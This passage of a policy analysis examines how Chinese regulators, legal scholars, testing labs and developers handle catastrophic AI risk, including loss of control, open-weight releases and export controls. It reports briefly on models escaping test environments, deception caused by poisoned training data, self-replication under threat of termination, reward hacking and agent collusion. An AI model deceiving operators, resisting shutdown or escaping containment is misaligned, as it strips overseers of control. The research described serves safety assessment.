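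1. Weaknesses in the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning and biased data.
2. Leaps in models' abilities, which make cyberattacks easier and bring a risk of "extreme" loss of control.
3. Agents with extensive permissions, including OpenClaw, which attackers can turn into spies or springboards.
4. Misuse, including illegal content, research that crosses ethical limits, and lost jobs.
5. "Technological hegemony", including export controls.

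Wang said that models had recently escaped their test environments and attacked real systems outside, and that the risk called for a high degree of vigilance. Wang was speaking to a Chinese state television reporter at a domestic briefing for Cybersecurity Week, which makes the remarks better evidence for the concern reading than a speech at the United Nations would be. But they have no legal force, and Wang treated loss of control, along with the discovery of software vulnerabilities, as part of a general upheaval in cybersecurity. State security minister Chen Yixin, writing less than two weeks later, did not give loss of control a heading.

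Wang's treatment of biology was narrower than Concordia AI's headline might suggest. Wang was concerned that AI makes it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to research that breaks ethical limits. Easier entry could also help someone who sets out to make a weapon and would not submit the project to an ethics committee. Frontier developers usually worry about this second risk, but Wang did not mention it.

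The fifth item may also affect how Chinese regulators react to foreign tests. Wang accused certain countries of producing false reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. A CAC official who believed this would be slow to act on a foreign institute's finding that a Chinese model was dangerous. China would then depend even more on its own testers, who have so far published little on loss of control.

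### Binding law

China's existing AI rules leave out much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Zhou Hui and other Chinese legal experts explained in *Science* in 2025 that the rules concentrate on companies that provide AI services, and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A dangerous model could therefore do harm while its developer was testing it, or after anyone could download it, without being covered by the main rules.

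One newer regulation does cover research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures on ethics reviews for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The drafters removed a phrase that would have required committees only "where conditions permit". Binding checks this early are rare in Chinese AI regulation, and this one gives some support to the concern reading. How much depends on the assessment standards that CAICT and another standards institute are preparing, because a committee could review privacy and consent without considering whether a model might resist shutdown.

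The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law has a higher legal status but less practical effect. Li (2026), in *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives*, a report for a state science newspaper, describes the revision as introducing an AI security framework and setting a higher bar. Concordia AI's view that it created no new duties is more convincing, because the AI clause (Article 20) is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which sets out what the state will do. A company would find it hard to violate Article 20, so the clause is weak evidence for either reading of the framework.

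A general AI Law could do much more. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but in 2025 the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research". Legal scholars have written their own drafts. These have no official status, but some of the scholars advise on policy.

The drafts have given more attention to extreme risks over time. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 draft by the legal scholars Zhang and Yang, set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and allowed developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. By early 2026, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, where Zhang teaches, wrote that AI's risks were changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They wanted technical safety standards for frontier models and accountability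 for extreme risks.

A rival group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed requiring developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, to guard against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The group would apply the same duties to agents. Zhou Hui, who wants the central government to be able to suspend dangerous projects, leads the work.

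A third group, at Nanjing University, published a much shorter draft of 13 pages in April 2026. It is meant to be a basic law that leaves details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat AI in critical infrastructure, courts and health care as high risk. The high-risk category also includes systems whose capabilities could trigger systemic risk, but the capabilities it names, such as "social mobilization" and wide dissemination, seem to reflect concern about public order more than about loss of control.

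Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, and proposed a permanent centre to do both. The centre would grade a model by its ability and by how widely it might spread, which is closer to frontier practice than TC260's method. They did not think regulation was urgent yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly.

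It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified statute because conditions were not ripe and the technology was changing too fast, in their view. Later official statements were more favourable to legislation. On 31 July Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the state planning agency, said the agency would speed up work on the AI Law. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, made a weaker promise, telling a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into legislation. On 3 November the planning agency again promised faster legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

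Standards for the whole life cycle could cover models still in development, which most current rules do not. But the planning agency is also responsible for spreading AI through the economy, and it does not pass laws. Jiang spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and safety, and of offering a governance plan with "Chinese wisdom", which sounds diplomatic. A promise like this is consistent with all three readings. The text of a bill would be much more informative, especially if it gave somebody the power to stop a model's release.

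China can regulate quickly when it wants to. The CAC and its partners published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finalized them in April 2026 and brought them into force in July. The rules ban virtual partners for minors. The draft also required a form of human control, in which a person had to take over when a user was at risk of suicide. The final version replaced this with "necessary intervention measures", which companies should find easier to provide at scale.

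The CAC took only seven months to turn its draft rules on companion apps into binding ones. TC260 had said it intended to write a standard on loss of control eleven months before that draft appeared. The comparison is a little unfair to those working on loss of control, because companion apps have identifiable users and regulators have long experience of protecting children online.

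## What Chinese developers do about the same risks

Chinese law leaves developers largely free to decide how to handle catastrophic risk, so their conduct is a separate test of convergence. A company that tests for weapons risks or delays a release when no rule requires it has adopted part of frontier practice. But that choice is evidence about why TC260 wrote the Framework only if the state had some part in the choice. Developers can have other reasons for caution, such as customers' concerns, American sanctions or the chance to sell access to a model before releasing it for free.

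### Promises abroad and at home

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, made one of the firmest promises of any Chinese developer when it signed the Seoul commitments, which require companies to set limits on risk and stay within them. But when METR found twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese company was among them. At least seven other signatories had not published one either. Companies without a policy were becoming easier to notice, because the number with such frameworks had more than doubled that year, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

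The main domestic pledge comes from China's AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the state think tank CAICT. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and research the safety of newer systems such as agents. The pledge launched in Shanghai in July 2025 built on these commitments.

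The domestic pledge is easier to keep than the Seoul one because it sets no threshold. A company could have a safety team, test its model thoroughly, find that it helps amateurs make a pathogen, and still release it without breaking the pledge. The state was also more closely connected to this pledge than to Zhipu's signature in Seoul. Much of what the alliance asked for, especially on data and infrastructure, was already familiar from Chinese cybersecurity rules, so the pledge fits the repackaging reading fairly well.

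Some Western developers have weakened their safety commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. None of the nine scored above C- for its preparations against existential risk, and most scored D or below. If Chinese and Western commitments look more alike than they did in 2024, these weaker Western pledges are part of the reason.

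### Yellow and red lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published in 2025. It is separate from TC260's Framework, despite the similar name.

The laboratory explained the method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first assessment of real models. Assessors first set red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept. They then work out yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and serve as early warnings. Each scenario combines the setting where the model runs, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For a biological attack, an assessor might consider a public chatbot, a malicious user with little training, and the model's ability to find mistakes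 in laboratory procedures.

A model's position relative to the lines determines what its developer should do:

- Green zone: release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow zone: strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment.
- Red zone: suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen far enough.

The red zone sets a condition for halting that can apply before anything has gone wrong, which TC260's Framework lacks. The two documents also use similar factors differently. TC260 combines a system's setting, intelligence and scale of use into one general grade, while the laboratory assesses whether a particular ability could lead to a particular disaster in a given setting. An assessor using the laboratory's method would be less likely to overlook a dangerous model that had no users yet.

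Zhou Bowen directs the laboratory and has chaired TC260's AI safety working group since March 2026, so red lines could enter Chinese standards through him, but this has not visibly happened. The laboratory and Concordia AI can recommend a suspension but cannot impose one on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### What the laboratory found

In July 2025 the laboratory reported on 18 models. Eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None crossed a red line. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment of five of the seven areas with 13 newer models. Eight of these came from six Chinese companies, not including DeepSeek.

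| Area | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 update added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex and realistic attacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Tests of newer models persuading one another |
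| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | The effect of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that change as they build up memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Agents that are short of resources or face termination |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No new tests |

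These are mostly the subjects that frontier developers worry about, and the laboratory used similar terms and also ran tests. For biological risk, for example, it asked models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, measured their hazardous knowledge, and checked whether they refused dangerous requests. Its uncertainty about the result resembles the trouble Anthropic had with its own quick biology tests.

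The laboratory said in 2025 that biology and chemistry needed more detailed study, so it is odd that it left them out in February. Good biological tests are expensive and sensitive, which may fully explain the omission. Still, it fits the impression that Chinese experts worry less about AI-assisted weapons than American experts do.

The February results on deception were more worrying, because contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of the training data made models dishonest in unrelated areas. Officials who presented version 3.0 of TC260's Framework also wanted better checks for contaminated data. The laboratory's experiment gives them a reason beyond routine data security, because contaminated data can produce a model that misleads its operators.

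Liu and colleagues also tested remedies, with mixed success. One method made models harder to persuade, reducing shifts in their opinions by up to 62% without lowering their general capability. Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that picked up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools. In the cyber tests, models solved easy and moderately difficult problems but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they often could not recover from mistakes. The cyber result went out of date quickly, because the laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than six months later.

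The zones are also hard to apply to published models. In 2025 the laboratory put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment. But 13 of the 18 were open models that anyone could already download, so their developers could no longer control deployment even if they accepted the result. The assessments would have more influence if developers commissioned them before release.

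A state-backed laboratory chose to spend money looking for deception and self-replication, which is some evidence that China is concerned about these risks. The reports are in English, which helps China's reputation abroad, but English is also the normal language of AI research. More importantly, neither list includes any of the laboratory's own models, so we do not know whether it would suspend one for crossing a red line.

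### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the same kinds of danger over time in models from 15 developers worldwide. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the first report, describes two scores for each model. The capability score comes from tests of abilities such as exploiting software flaws, and the safety score comes from tests of behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and being honest. The Risk Index reflects both scores, so a model that becomes more capable will have a higher index unless its safeguards also improve.

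In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Trends varied among developers within each country. The indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests that these companies improved their safeguards. Tencent's index for biological risk rose steeply, as did the American company xAI's for loss of control.

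Safeguards were often poor. Only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests in one set of harmful biology questions, and only 15% did in another. The measure for loss of control is less direct because it relies partly on an honesty test. Only four models scored above 80 points on that test. A dishonest model could mislead its operators about its abilities or plans, but it might never resist them.

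Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, announced in May in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Commercial pressure could explain the difference. A company whose chatbot helps a fraudster may hear from customers, journalists and the police, and it can respond by training the model to refuse. Few customers ask whether a model would resist shutdown, and Chinese regulators do not publicly require companies to test for it.

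TC260, by contrast, was increasing its attention to loss of control, the subject of some of the most detailed additions in version 3.0. That version came out after the spring report, so it could not have affected the results, but earlier versions had already discussed the danger. If they had changed developers' priorities much, we would expect some sign of it by 2026. However, the monitor also includes American companies, so the stagnation may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the effect of Chinese guidance.

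In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from changes to the tests. Even so, such a large rise would be unlikely if safeguards were keeping up with abilities. As an outside observer, Concordia AI cannot make a developer act when a model crosses the threshold. It also has an interest in drawing attention to alarming results, though an organisation seeking official favour might have left out the unflattering figures for Chinese models.

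### Caution at four companies

Zhipu gave one of the clearest signs of caution by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Wagner and Lindblad reported on the staged release on 10 September 2026, and the weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Holding the weights back at first lets a developer watch how people use the model, fix its safeguards and block abusive accounts. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the delay also gives defenders time to repair them before attackers get their own copies.

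The state may have encouraged Zhipu to delay publishing the weights. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. But Zhipu also had a reputation to repair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an evaluation of the previous version, GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety. Publishing the weights late also lets a company charge for access in the meantime. Any of these motives would have been enough. We would learn more if Zhipu said what result during the first stage would have made it cancel the second.

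Moonshot said on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still planned to publish the weights. For an open-weight model, reducing an ability is a better precaution than training the model to refuse, because users can often remove refusals with a little extra training. They may also be able to restore the ability, but that should take more skill, data and computing power.

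The announcement came eight days after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. Moonshot probably needed longer than that to alter and test such a large model, but it could have known about the proposal in advance because the commerce ministry had consulted leading companies. The timing makes state influence more plausible here than in Zhipu's case, but Moonshot was also under foreign pressure. The US government had just ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which China's commerce ministry condemned in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A developer hoping to keep foreign customers would want to look safe that week regardless of the Chinese government's views.

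Wagner and Lindblad reported in mid-October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The domestic pledge asks companies for something similar, but ByteDance runs some of China's largest consumer apps and would need many people to handle content and data rules anyway. Whether the department brings ByteDance closer to frontier practice depends on whether it can delay a model over the product teams' objections, an authority that most Western policies leave vague. If it mainly prepares for the regulator's content tests, it will be continuing work that ByteDance already had to do.

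DeepSeek, by contrast, apparently sought no credit for its testing. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but had not published the results. A company that cared only about its image would have announced such tests, unless the results were bad. The secrecy is modest evidence that somebody at DeepSeek wanted to know whether the models posed these risks, though the company may also have been preparing for questions from officials. Outsiders cannot check how well DeepSeek did the tests or whether a bad result would have changed anything.

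Concordia AI's October brief also covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is close to TC260's example of models that exploit flaws in a test environment, but DeepSeek has a strong commercial reason to fix it, since customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its results.

### Is openness safe?

We have to weigh all these precautions against the Chinese industry's habit of publishing the weights of its leading models. Under a frontier safety framework, a developer should protect a dangerous model's weights from theft, and a company that publishes them gives up all such protection.

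*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for advanced open-weight models, raises much the same objection as TC260 did in version 3.0, that nobody can recall the weights or stop people from getting round the safeguards. Its survey of several jurisdictions, including China, found large differences in safety practice and no common standard. The risks of release are also hard to foresee, because somebody may later connect an apparently harmless model to much better tools.

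Supporters of openness also make safety arguments. Researchers can inspect an open model and check its developer's claims, but they need the company's permission to do this with a closed one. TC260 listed the difficulty of auditing closed models as a risk in version 3.0. Defenders can run an open model on their own computers without sending secrets to a supplier. An open model may also help where a closed one refuses, as the victims of the Hugging Face break-in found. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to control a technology that everyone relies on.

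Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to existing dangers. If a comparable model is already available for download, releasing another adds little danger. This argument weakens as Chinese models approach the frontier, because the newest one may then be the first model that capable that anyone can use without supervision. But if open models are only a few months behind closed ones, the safeguards on closed models also achieve less, mostly giving the world a few months to prepare.

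The answer probably also differs between risks. In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can help a defender patch it, so wide access has benefits as well as harms. The case for open release is weakest in biology, because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. The case is mixed for loss of control, because outside researchers could discover a tendency to deceive that the developer had missed, but no one could then shut down every copy of the model.

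*Beyond the Binary* proposes replacing the choice between open and closed models with degrees of access that depend on the risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that the Chinese government may introduce similar graded rules for open-weight models. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were already warning in July that a shift could be imminent.

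Chinese companies initially chose openness for reasons other than safety. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account in late 2022, when Chinese developers were shaken by American chip restrictions and, a month later, by ChatGPT. Free models helped latecomers find users, and the state supported them. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the government benefits because open models widen the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

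Graham Webster reasonably concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* that officials cannot have thought the risk unacceptable, since they allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to be released openly. Officials had no obvious legal power to intervene, because China's main AI rules exempt open-sourcing, but Chinese regulators can usually make their wishes known to a large company without one. Supporters of the concern reading could more plausibly reply that officials may have judged these models tolerable and might judge a later one differently. Even so, concern about catastrophe has not yet outweighed the benefits of openness in any known case.

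### The October export controls

The government came closest to restricting these models on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, lists models, agents and computing clusters among the areas covered. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and require export licences for technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

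Their stated reasons sound much like TC260's. According to Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that non-state or malicious groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and that the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the ministry's published answers to reporters also use *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, in a passage that covers AI, biomedicine and solar power together. Since solar panels can't resist shutdown, the ministry must have meant technology getting out of the hands of the people who are supposed to control it.

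The exemptions are generous. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms if it used its own cloud. It would get a nearly automatic licence to publish a restricted technology openly, and the controls would not cover anything already in the public domain.

A regulator worried mainly about catastrophe would probably not have treated open publication more leniently than installation for a single foreign customer, because nobody can supervise or reverse open publication. Exempting online services makes sense, since the developer can still monitor them and cut off users. A wish to guard a national asset does not explain the leniency toward publication either, because publication gives the asset away. The most likely explanation is that Beijing still wants the world to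 build on Chinese models.

Companies already have to register certain technology transfers while the ministries finish the rules. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), mainly requires the names of the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. It does not list safety test results. Registration also applies when a foreign buyer takes control of a technology's Chinese owner, which is a matter of industrial policy. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days would leave officials little time to examine what the companies' models could do.

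The ban on malicious-code technology could have more effect, because a company cannot apply for a licence to export a banned technology. If the final catalogue covers general-purpose models that are good enough at writing such code, developers will have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. That would be close to a capability threshold, and the first in Chinese law to determine whether a company may publish a model. If the catalogue covers only specialised hacking tools, developers will release leading models much as before. The ministries took comments until 15 November and said that most of the listed technologies had specific technical indicators, so the final wording should show which scope they intend. Wagner and Lindblad do not expect the controls to end open-weight releases.
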